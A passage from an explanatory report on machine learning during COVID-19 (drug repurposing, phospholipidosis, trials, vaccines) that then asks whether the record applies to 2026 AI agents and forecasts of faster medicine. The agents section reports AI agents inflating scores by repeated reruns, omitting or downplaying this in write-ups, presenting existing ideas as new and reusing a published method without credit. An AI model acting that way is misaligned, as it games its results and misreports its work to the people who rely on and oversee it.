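The facts the search connected were also already public. Chemists had reported baricitinib's strong effect on AAK1 in 2016, according to *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors*. Virologists had also studied AAK1 as a way to block other viruses. But apparently nobody had connected the two findings for COVID-19. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, credits AI with speeding up this step.

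The link to AAK1 gave doctors a reason to choose baricitinib over competing drugs. Suppressing the immune system of someone with a dangerous infection is risky, and a drug that might also keep the virus out of cells looked safer. ACTT-2 began enrolling patients on 8 May 2020, three months after the recommendation. Without that recommendation, the trial's organisers might have picked ruxolitinib or started later.

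Baricitinib works, but it is still unclear whether BenevolentAI was entirely right about why. Laboratory tests confirmed that it binds AAK1, and it reduced infection in clumps of human liver cells. But the RECOVERY trial did not measure the amount of virus in patients, and blocking inflammation could explain the whole benefit, as it does for steroids. By Smith and colleagues' figures, ruxolitinib binds AAK1 about 270 times more weakly than baricitinib does. A large trial comparing the two could have shown whether AAK1 matters, but nobody ran one.

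### How good were the other computed candidates?

Other teams' searches produced long lists of drugs. *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19* describes one search that picked 41 drugs and another that screened 8,565 and kept 40. The list of 41 came from a knowledge graph much like BenevolentAI's. Smith and colleagues note that it included steroids, which turned out to work, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that did not. To their knowledge, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials. A doctor reading the list in spring 2020 could not have known which of the 41 to prescribe.

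The best evidence on how accurate such lists were comes from *Network medicine framework for identifying drug-repurposing opportunities for COVID-19* (2021). Morselli Gysi, do Valle and colleagues ranked up to 6,340 drugs in 12 ways and fixed the rankings on 15 April 2020, before laboratory tests on the drugs began. All the rankings used a map of which human proteins bind to each other, with 332 marked as proteins the virus binds to. Some were based on the number of steps on the map between a drug's target proteins and the virus's. Others used a neural network trained on known links between drugs, proteins and diseases.

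The laboratory then tested 918 of the drugs on infected monkey kidney cells. Of these, 37 had a strong effect on the virus, 40 had a weak effect, 35 poisoned the cells and 806 had no effect. The ranking that best predicted these results came from the step-counting method and had an AUC of only 0.63. The neural network's rankings predicted them less well, but were better at predicting which drugs doctors were already testing in COVID-19 trials, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.76. Since the network had learned from existing treatments, it may have been better at predicting which drugs doctors would try than which would stop the virus.

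Morselli Gysi and colleagues combined the 12 rankings into one, and nine of its top 100 drugs were active. They compare this 9% hit rate with the 0.8% that another laboratory found when it screened 12,000 compounds without ranking them. That baseline is too weak, because most of the 12,000 were not approved drugs and the other laboratory ran a different test. Among the 918 drugs in their own test, 8.4% were active, so 100 picked at random would have included about eight active drugs, compared with the ranking's nine. This comparison assumes that all of the top 100 were tested, as the published list implies.

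Human judgement seemed to help more. A physician-scientist went through the top tenth of the combined ranking, removed toxic drugs and near-duplicates, and arrived at 74 drugs, of which 21 (28%) were active. But the laboratory tested these drugs at doses up to 20 micromolar, compared with 8 for the others. More drugs work at higher doses, so this may explain some of the improvement.

The team also tested 11 of the active drugs in human liver cells, and six worked. They give the success rate as 62%, although 6 out of 11 is 55%. The rate would be 62%, or 8 out of 13, if they also counted chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine as successes because earlier laboratory work had found them active, but both drugs later failed in patients.

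None of the six became a standard treatment, but one may still be useful. In a German trial published in 2025, 2% of people who used a nasal spray containing azelastine, an allergy drug, caught COVID-19, compared with 7% on placebo. The trial had only 450 participants, and the researchers behind the spray had chosen azelastine using a different computer method.

The top-ranked drug, ritonavir, had no effect in the cell test. *Looking at COVID-19 from a Systems Biology Perspective* mentions that it is now one of the two drugs in Paxlovid, but it is included only because it slows the body's breakdown of the other, nirmatrelvir. The ranking had not predicted this use.

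Even a perfect ranking on this test would have missed the most useful treatments, because the test measured only whether a drug stopped the virus from multiplying in kidney cells. Steroids save lives by calming the immune system, and baricitinib may well do the same. The test couldn't detect that effect because a dish of kidney cells has no immune system.

### Why so many drugs looked antiviral

Many drugs that stopped the virus in cells did so through a side effect of no use to patients. By mid-2021, laboratories had reported that 1,974 drugs and experimental compounds worked against the virus in cells. Most of these act on human proteins with no obvious connection to the virus, so it was odd that so many worked. *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2* (Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues, 2021) found that a large share shared a side effect called phospholipidosis,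 a buildup of fatty molecules inside cells.

These drugs are cationic and amphiphilic, meaning that their molecules carry a positive charge and have a greasy part. They collect in the compartments where a cell breaks down fats and disrupt that breakdown, causing fatty molecules called phospholipids to build up (phospholipidosis). The disruption probably also interferes with the small bubbles of fatty membrane in which the virus copies itself.

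Across 16 drugs at six doses each, more phospholipidosis went with less virus. Several of the drugs also bind to sigma receptors, a type of human protein, and the team had first thought that this was how they blocked the virus. But when the researchers tested more than 50 molecules, how tightly a molecule bound the receptors had little to do with how well it stopped the virus. They then altered one of the best molecules so that it no longer bound the receptors, and it still stopped the virus and caused phospholipidosis.

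To see how common the problem was, Tummino and colleagues checked 310 compounds that 12 earlier laboratory screens had found active. About 60% had the charge and greasiness typical of drugs that cause phospholipidosis, and 34% also resembled a drug already known to cause it. They then gave four such drugs to infected mice. The drugs reached high concentrations in the lungs but had little effect on the amount of virus, which remdesivir reduced by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

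The mouse experiment leaves open the possibility that phospholipidosis could help patients. Even after 15 days on one of the drugs, the mice showed no sign of phospholipidosis in their lungs, so the treatment may have been too short to cause it. *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2* (Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues, 2023) disputes that phospholipidosis explains the drugs' antiviral effect in cells. In human lung cells, chloroquine caused phospholipidosis but did not stop the virus, while the antidepressant fluoxetine did. The team concludes that the results depend on the type of cell. If they are right, rejecting every drug that causes phospholipidosis would exclude some that work. But both teams' results suggest that success in the most commonly used cells was a poor reason to start a trial.

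Phospholipidosis may also explain why Morselli Gysi and colleagues could not find a mechanism shared by most of their 77 active drugs. Thirteen of the 77 were antipsychotics, many of which are greasy and positively charged. The network ranking was based on the proteins that drugs target, so it could not detect an effect that comes from the chemistry of the whole molecule.

Phospholipidosis is a confounder for machine learning, much like the letters on the chest X-rays. A model trained on these laboratory results would partly learn to recognise greasy, charged molecules and would score well on further tests in the same cells. But here the mistake was in the laboratory data, so a prospective test in the same laboratory would not have revealed it. Researchers have since used machine learning to help with the problem. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* describes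 laboratory tests of more than 5,000 drugs for phospholipidosis and a model that predicts which other drugs will cause it.

### How trials became the bottleneck

Doctors had thousands of candidate drugs and could properly test only a few. Tummino and colleagues counted 316 trials of drugs that probably cause phospholipidosis and estimated that the trials cost over $6 billion. About 180 of them tested chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine. Those two drugs were heavily publicized, so better laboratory work might not have prevented many of their trials.

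Most trials of COVID-19 treatments were too small to show whether the treatments worked. Suppose 14% of patients die without a drug, and the drug reduces that by a fifth, to 11.2%. With 100 patients in each group, the expected result is 14 deaths against 11. A drug with no effect would do at least that well by chance more than a quarter of the time. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 3,000 patients per group. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the registered trials and found that only about 5% of treatment groups were in trials that were both randomised and large enough.

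RECOVERY avoided this problem by making it easy for ordinary hospitals to take part. It ran in 177 hospital organisations. Doctors entered a patient's details on a website, which assigned the treatment at random. Staff filled in one follow-up form, and the trial took data on deaths from routine health records, so it had the main result for more than 99% of patients. A patient could be in several comparisons at once, such as one testing baricitinib and another testing aspirin, so one person could help to answer more than one question. Once the trial had an answer on one drug, the organisers could add another without setting up a new trial.

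The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. By the end of June it had shown that hydroxychloroquine and the HIV drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir did not reduce deaths. It had also shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid from the 1950s, reduced deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others who needed oxygen. NHS England estimated in March 2021 that dexamethasone had saved about a million lives worldwide. Doctors had argued for years about using steroids for severe lung infections, so nobody had needed AI to suggest the drug.

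BenevolentAI took two days to identify baricitinib as a possible COVID-19 treatment, but US regulators first authorised its use in November 2020, nine months after the company recommended it. The RECOVERY trial began testing the drug in February 2021 and reported its result in March 2022, two years after the search. A faster search would therefore have saved almost no time.

A more accurate search could have saved a lot of time. RECOVERY had published results on nine other treatments by the time it reported on baricitinib, which is quick for a trial but few compared with the 1,974 compounds that had worked in cells. If a ranking had reliably put the best ten at the top, doctors could have tested the right drugs in the first wave. The rankings of 2020 were not accurate enough for trial organisers to rely on.

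### Designing new antivirals

The COVID Moonshot used machine learning to speed up chemistry. This open project set out in March 2020 to design a new drug against the virus's main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to multiply. Scientists at Diamond Light Source, a British X-ray facility, had published images of small molecular fragments attached to the enzyme. The project asked chemists around the world for ways to build these fragments into a drug, and they sent in more than 18,000 designs.

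The project then had to work out which designs a laboratory could make quickly. PostEra, a company that helped found the project, had a neural network trained on published reactions to predict what a mixture of chemicals will produce. Its software used the network to search backwards from each design for a series of reactions that began with ingredients a supplier had in stock. PostEra said it planned routes for thousands of molecules in under 48 hours, a job that would have taken chemists three or four weeks. Chemists used the results to decide what to make, and other models helped predict which compounds would bind well.

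The Moonshot team reported in *Science* in 2023 that it had made more than 2,400 compounds and obtained over 490 X-ray structures of compounds attached to the enzyme. Several of the compounds blocked the virus in cells at low doses, and the team published everything without patents. It also says that the Japanese company Shionogi used its structures when developing ensitrelvir, a pill that Japan has approved. The non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative took over development of the Moonshot's own compounds and chose a candidate, DNDI-6510, but none of the compounds had reached a trial in people as of 2025. AI-designed drugs for other diseases have since got further.

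Pfizer targeted the same enzyme in the same year and had a drug on the market by the end of 2021. Its chemists started from a molecule that the company had designed against the related SARS virus in 2003, altered it so that patients could take it as a pill, and first made nirmatrelvir in July 2020. In a trial of high-risk patients, the drug reduced hospital admissions and deaths by almost 90%. Pfizer has credited AI and supercomputers with speeding up parts of the work, but its chemists' published account mostly describes conventional drug design. Pfizer also had the money and staff to start safety tests and manufacturing early. The Moonshot's volunteers did not, and planning the chemistry faster could not make up for that lack of resources.

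Both projects used protein structures from laboratories, not predictions from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Chinese researchers released a structure of the main protease in early February 2020. Two weeks later, an American team published a structure of the spike, the protein the virus uses to attach to cells. DeepMind released its first predictions on 5 March and chose proteins that had received less attention. Its prediction for one of them, ORF3a, proved accurate when a laboratory determined the structure a few months later. Another prediction helped a team in California complete its structure of a protein called Nsp2, parts of which were unclear in its microscope images.

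These additions were useful, but none of the main drugs or vaccines depended on them. The much better AlphaFold 2 became freely available only in July 2021, after laboratories had determined more than 1,000 structures of the virus's proteins. The pandemic was therefore a poor test of AlphaFold, which is most valuable for proteins that few laboratories are studying.

### The vaccines

Designing the first vaccines took days and testing them took most of a year. Moderna's timeline is typical.

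| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists' sequence of the virus's genome is public |
| 13 January | Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July | Final trial begins, with 30,000 volunteers |
| 16 November | First results show about 94% protection |
| 18 December | US regulators authorise the vaccine |

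The design was so quick because most of the research was already done. By 2017, biologists studying MERS, another coronavirus disease, had worked out that changing two of the spike protein's building blocks would hold it in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Other researchers had spent decades making mRNA, the genetic instructions in the vaccine, safe and stable enough to inject. Once the new sequence was public, Moderna could apply both.

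The testing was quick by normal standards too, since the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. Companies started each stage of their trials before the previous one had finished, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Governments paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the groups.

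Machine learning saved some time in vaccine development. Moderna has said algorithms helped refine its mRNA sequences. Pfizer says a machine learning tool for checking trial data made the data ready for review 22 hours after the trial reached the required number of infections, instead of the usual month or so. Both claims come from the companies themselves. Even if checking data takes a month less, the vaccine arrives a month earlier only if nothing else delays it.

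The best-documented case is Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. A vaccine trial can produce a result only after enough volunteers have caught the disease, so it finishes sooner in places where infections are about to rise. A team led by Dimitris Bertsimas at MIT built a model to predict these places, and the company used it to choose trial sites. Bertsimas and colleagues estimate that this shortened the trial by six to eight weeks and reduced the number of volunteers needed from 60,000 to 45,000. Infections rose in many countries late in 2020, so the trial might have finished early even without the model, but finishing even three or four weeks sooner would have mattered in the deadliest winter of the pandemic.

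## Does a record from 2020 apply to the AI of 2026?

The record from 2020 is a fair guide to claims made with AI in 2026 that rest on a model's score on limited data, because even a much better model would fail with data from too few patients or the wrong ones. It applies poorly to calculations and proofs that other people can check directly. Today's AI agents use a language model to search for information, write programs and run them with little supervision. They could fix many of the statistical faults in the 2020 work, but in open-ended research they have made some of the same mistakes.

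### How the reference class decides the forecast

Reference class forecasting estimates the chance of an outcome from how often it happened in similar past cases. If 9 of a builder's last 12 kitchens finished late, a customer should start from a 75% chance that the next one will be late, whatever the builder says. The theory behind the method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a project tend to be too optimistic because they think about its details and neglect how similar projects turned out.

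Every new case belongs to many classes, which can lead to very different forecasts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief.

The BMJ review shows how much the choice matters when estimating the chance that a new COVID-19 prognostic model was at low risk of bias. Wynants and colleagues gave that rating to 7 of 381 new models (1.8%). The figure was 3 of 368 (0.8%) for models meant for people already infected and 4 of 13 (31%) for models meant for the general population. The 31% is shaky because all four of those models are versions of QCovid from a single study.

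A forecast about AI and science could use any of several reference classes: pandemic prediction models, all machine learning in science, or AI-written mathematics, where agents have solved famous open problems. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class, which needs a large sample of closely similar cases, from an analogy, which can rest on a few loosely similar ones. By that standard, the pandemic tools are a good reference class for the next model that uses hospital records to predict deaths, but only an analogy for an agent that plans and runs its own experiments. Forecasters can use an analogy to decide which mistakes to look for, but they can't get a percentage from it.

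### Leakage across the sciences

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to treating the record as a base rate. They see the pandemic tools as one case of a failure found in many sciences. Their main evidence is a survey of published reports of data leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page gives the latest count, from May 2024, of 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reports.

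The Cambridge review of chest scans is one of the 41. The table compares it with some of the others.

| Field | Year of report | Papers examined | Papers with leakage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology | 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Computer security | 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry | 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| COVID-19 chest scans | 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
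| Neuroimaging | 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Twenty of the reports give both the number of papers examined and the number with leakage. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The chest-scan papers had the fourth-lowest share of the 20, which makes the pandemic literature hard to dismiss as the product of an emergency. But 55% is probably too high for science as a whole, since researchers tend to look for leakage where they already suspect it. The survey also counts test data that don't represent the people a claim is about as leakage. This broad definition covers some of the problems with the chest scans and the cough recordings.

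Kapoor and Narayanan themselves investigated research on predicting the outbreak of civil war. Several political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models did this much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four papers that made the comparison, which nobody could have detected just by reading them. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

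*Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in AI as Normal Technology, blames hype more than anything else for leakage. When researchers expect too much of a model and it does badly, they assume they made a mistake and keep adjusting it, though the outcome may just be hard to predict. If it does well, they accept the result instead of checking for leakage. The inflated score then becomes the one to beat, and some researchers have said they can't publish honest work because it scores lower. This account rests mostly on experience, and nobody has measured how much of the leakage is due to hype.

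Their essay also gives an example that inexperience is unlikely to explain. In December 2023, two papers in *Nature*, from Google DeepMind and a laboratory in Berkeley, reported that researchers had used AI to find 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41. According to the essay, critics showed that the laboratory had misidentified most of the 41 and that the rest were already known. A check of 250 compounds from the longer list found mostly junk.

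The survey is explicitly limited to research in which a model's performance is the evidence for a scientific claim. If a network scores 0.95 on chest scans, that score is the only evidence that it can detect COVID-19, so an error in the score leaves the claim unsupported. An AI-written proof is different because a mathematician can check it without knowing anything about the AI's past performance. The base rate is therefore relevant to new disease predictors and lists of promising materials, but has little bearing on proofs.

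### Has the technology outgrown the record?

AI companies make the best case that the record is out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI can now automate a major part of AI research. He cites measurements by METR, an evaluation group, of the longest tasks that models can complete half the time. The length of these tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by May 2026, and has risen since. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also says its Claude models can handle the incremental work between major advances, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Both accounts come from AI companies and concern AI research, not medicine.

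By this argument, the tools that failed in the pandemic were different in kind from AI agents. A network trained on chest X-rays could only turn an image into a number. It could not recognize that the uninfected patients were small children. An agent can open the files, look up where a collection of images came from and rewrite the analysis.

Agents might also make up for missing expertise. MIT Technology Review reported that many of the tools came from AI researchers who knew too little medicine or from doctors who knew too little statistics. In a 2022 news article in *Nature*, excerpted by Machine Learning Times, Kapoor complained that people sell machine learning as something a scientist can pick up in a few hours. He pointed out that nobody would expect an online course to teach a chemist to run a laboratory. A model trained on the literature of both medicine and statistics would have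 smaller gaps in its knowledge of each.

One of the best-known demonstrations of an automated scientist is weaker than it sounds. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system's developers submitted three papers and one passed. At that acceptance rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would have passed. Peer review is also a poor check on whether the work happened. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described.

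### Data and institutions as the cause

Those who consider the 2020 record obsolete assume that the pandemic tools failed for lack of skill. Another explanation is that the data were poor and academic institutions rewarded the wrong work. If so, we can learn little from the record about models of any kind. Experts at the Alan Turing Institute's workshops came close to this view when they stressed the shortage of robust and timely data.

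In the BMJ review, models for patients with COVID-19 were developed with data on a median of 397 people and 71 events. Models for the general population had a median of more than 1.6 million people and 1,867 events, because some of their developers could use records that health systems already kept. Wynants and colleagues found too small a sample in 69% of the entries for patients but in only 1 of the 13 for the general population. The methods were often similar, so most of the difference came from the data available to the developers.

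Even the large databases contained few or no COVID-19 cases, so eight of the 13 general-population models predicted a substitute, such as hospital admission for pneumonia or flu. An AI agent with the same databases would also have had to choose between a huge sample of patients with other illnesses and a tiny sample of COVID-19 patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan supply much of the evidence about institutions, although they also blame hype. Their essay AI as Normal Technology points out that academics have to publish constantly, that negative results are nearly impossible to publish, and that peer reviewers don't normally check code. In one study of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, 93% did not. After a study fails to replicate, only 3% of later papers that cite it mention the failure. These problems existed before machine learning, and a better model would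 not remove them by itself.

Better models might still change how institutions work. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago, so a journal could use one to rerun the code behind every submission. But researchers can also use agents to write more submissions. Clune expects automated research to speed up discovery but warns that it could overload reviewers and add noise to the literature. The effect on quality depends on whether journals start using agents to check papers as quickly as researchers start using them to write papers.

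### Which failures would a better model remove?

The table sorts the main pandemic failures by cause and separates what a capable agent could have done in 2020 from what it would still have needed.

| Failure | Main cause | What an agent could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing calibration, mishandled gaps in the data, overfitting ignored | Lack of statistical skill or care | Redo the analysis | The original patient records |
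| Methods too poorly described to reproduce | Haste and weak incentives | Record every step | A journal or funder that insists on it |
| Copies of one scan in both training and test sets | Careless merging of collections | Compare the images and delete copies | Nothing |
| Children as the uninfected group | Ignorance of where the scans came from | Notice the problem | Scans of uninfected adults from the same hospitals |
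| Too few patients or deaths | No access to more records | Use fewer predictors or test an existing model | More patients |
| Recruitment bias | Who came forward for tests | Match volunteers by symptoms, if anyone recorded them | A different way of recruiting |
| Drift | New treatments, vaccines and variants | Recalibrate the model | Recent deaths and recoveries |
| Drugs that worked only in cells | A misleading laboratory test | Suggest a check for phospholipidosis | A laboratory and a trial |
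| Predictions nobody needed | Developers built the tool before asking who would use it | Ask which decision it serves | Somebody able to act on it |

Better analysis would have dealt with the statistical errors, poor descriptions and duplicate scans. Kapoor and Narayanan say researchers can avoid the vast majority of errors if they know what to look for. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) sets out a 32-item checklist that they helped write for this purpose. Michael Roberts, who led the Cambridge review of chest scans, is another co-author. Busy researchers may skip the checklist, but an agent could work through it on every project at almost no cost.

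The BMJ review allows a rough estimate of how much an agent could have achieved by repairing analyses. If it had repaired all 151 entries whose only weakness was the analysis, the share at low risk of bias would have risen from 5% to 30%. But faults of analysis include small samples, which an agent could not have fixed with the data available. Small samples affected 408 of the 606 entries. Wynants and colleagues do not give the number among the 151, but if the proportion was the same, about 102 had too few patients. An agent could then have repaired only the other 49, raising the share at low risk to 13%.

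An agent could also have improved some entries just by describing their methods fully. The papers were too unclear for the reviewers to judge how researchers had chosen their patients in 115 entries, or how they had measured the outcome in 147. A full description would have shown that some of these methods were sound and others were faulty. But only 198 entries, a third of the total, had enough patients, so an agent that fixed every other fault would still have left the remaining two thirds with too few.

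That ceiling is less rigid than it looks, because the reviewers judged each sample against the method its developers had chosen. A team whose sample included 74 deaths could have used three predictors instead of 20. The smaller model would have been sounder, but it might not have predicted much better than a patient's age and oxygen level alone. Testing somebody else's model was often the better option, though a reliable test also needs plenty of patients. For many teams, the most useful advice an agent could have given was not to build a model. That would have reduced the number of bad papers, but it wouldn't have given doctors a better tool.

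### Do today's agents repeat the old mistakes?

An agent that could give this advice might still not follow it in its own work. The most direct evidence comes from AI research, where agents can run experiments without a laboratory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to refine a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Epoch compared their results with a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

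Both models' write-ups made the results look better than this. When progress stalled, the agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose such a method scores 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 73, which looks like a 3-point gain even though the method hasn't improved. COVID-19 teams made the same error when they tried several models on a few dozen patients and published the best score.

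The transcripts show that both agents made their version of this error even though they had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's transcript describes the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also presented existing ideas as new. A person therefore had to check everything, which cancels part of the time saved.

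Epoch's test of newer models had a leakage problem too, because the models' training data probably included the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried the method but dropped it after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, even for a model that already knows it. However, the test covers only one invention, and they stress that models are improving exceptionally fast.

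Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work. They took the main research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

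The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though 9 of 11 collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. They failed at choosing data and deciding when they had enough evidence. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented the failure of a few underpowered tests as a substantive finding. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An AI reviewer had warned the agents about many of these weaknesses, but they mostly just added caveats.

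The small samples, convenient data and overreaching conclusions are familiar from the pandemic reviews. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in their final papers. The task may explain the difference from Epoch's test. Epoch asked for a higher score, which reruns can inflate, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that would satisfy a reviewer.

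The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote the study, which acknowledges that members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether the software around the model was to blame, the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need to collect data from real-world experiments among the obstacles that might remain even if later agents overcome these mistakes.

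Recent results in theoretical physics are much more favourable. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 when it had no access to the web. One problem required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four, which had taken one of the original paper's authors about a day. Two weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as COVID-19 teams used scans of children to stand in for adults, but Astra solved the problem correctly.

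Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but when the experts rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each time, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. A chest-scan model of 2020 could not have exposed its developers' mistakes like this, because they trained it on the assumption that their labels were correct. The rechecking was one-sided, since the experts had less reason to review answers that matched their own. But the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so two independent errors would rarely produce the same one.

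This is strong evidence that the pandemic record no longer describes what AI can do with a well-defined calculation. But Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test, and the answers may have leaked, because some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems. They also graded only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, cautions that a matching number does not by itself show that the argument behind it is valid.

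The more important limit is that experts had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a related problem when the first proves too hard. Most COVID-19 teams had gone wrong by the equivalent stage, when they chose which scans to download and which patients to compare.

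## How much does a science speed up when ideas come faster?

Coming up with ideas faster speeds up a science a great deal only if testing them is also fast and cheap. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but doctors have to treat patients and wait to find out whether a drug works. If AI made drug discovery ten times faster but did nothing for clinical trials, a ten-year project would still take more than six years. The boldest forecasts for medicine therefore assume that AI will speed up experiments and trials too.

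### What people have claimed

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years start only once there is "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought this could happen as early as 2026.

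Amodei's later statements are bolder. On 23 September 2026 he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). Sina's Chinese report of the same remarks, *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), includes his condition that AI would have to play a part in every stage of biomedical research and development. In a video for investors that Anthropic released in November, ahead of its stock market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). The founders were more careful in their letter to investors, writing that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" such diseases.

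The US government has set a target for science as a whole. On 24 November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to research. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads it, says it will "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told reporters it would shorten discovery "from years to days or even hours", in a remark quoted by Scientific American. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI division, has argued that AI could cut a decade of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*

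| Claim | What would speed up | Implied speed-up | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | American science and engineering | 2 times | November 2035 |
| Amodei, 2024 | Biology and medicine | About 10 times (range 5 to 20) | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives |
| Hassabis | Drug discovery | More than 100 times | None reported |
| Kratsios | Discovery | Hundreds of times or more | None reported |
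| Amodei, November 2026 | The end of four kinds of disease | No rate given | November 2036 |

The largest numbers are about discovery, one stage of research, and the smallest is about research as a whole, so Kratsios's claim and the Genesis Mission's target could both come true. Amodei's 2026 claim is the hardest to fulfill, because a disease becomes a relic only after researchers have found a cure, tested it and got it to patients.

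Drug company executives are much more doubtful. Jeffrey Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such projections "complete BS" and said that Vertex had asked about 50 AI firms to analyse 10,000 compounds and had not got a usable drug. Eastmoney's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), which credits the story to the Wall Street Journal, appeared on 5 November, so Leiden was not responding to the investor video. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca was less harsh, but thought it was premature to say that AI will cure cancer. After the video came out, Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach said that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. The trade editor Ray Dogum agreed in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, arguing that biologists still understand too little for even a superintelligence to fill the gaps.

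Leiden's experience with the 50 firms is weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns only the search for compounds and some of the firms may have used models much weaker than today's. Lauterbach and Dogum object more broadly that some necessary medical knowledge can come only from slow work on living people.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up part of a process. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by:

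speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

The part in square brackets is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. The unimproved work still takes 1 − p, and the improved work takes p ÷ s. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, so discovery's share of the time, p, is 0.4. The figures are illustrative, but the ten-year total is realistic. Leiden (2026), in *Vertex’s executive chairman*, puts the average time from laboratory to approval at 10 to 15 years. If discovery becomes ten times faster, it takes 0.4 years instead of four, and the whole project takes 6.4 years instead of ten, which is about 1.6 times as fast.

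| Change | Discovery (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
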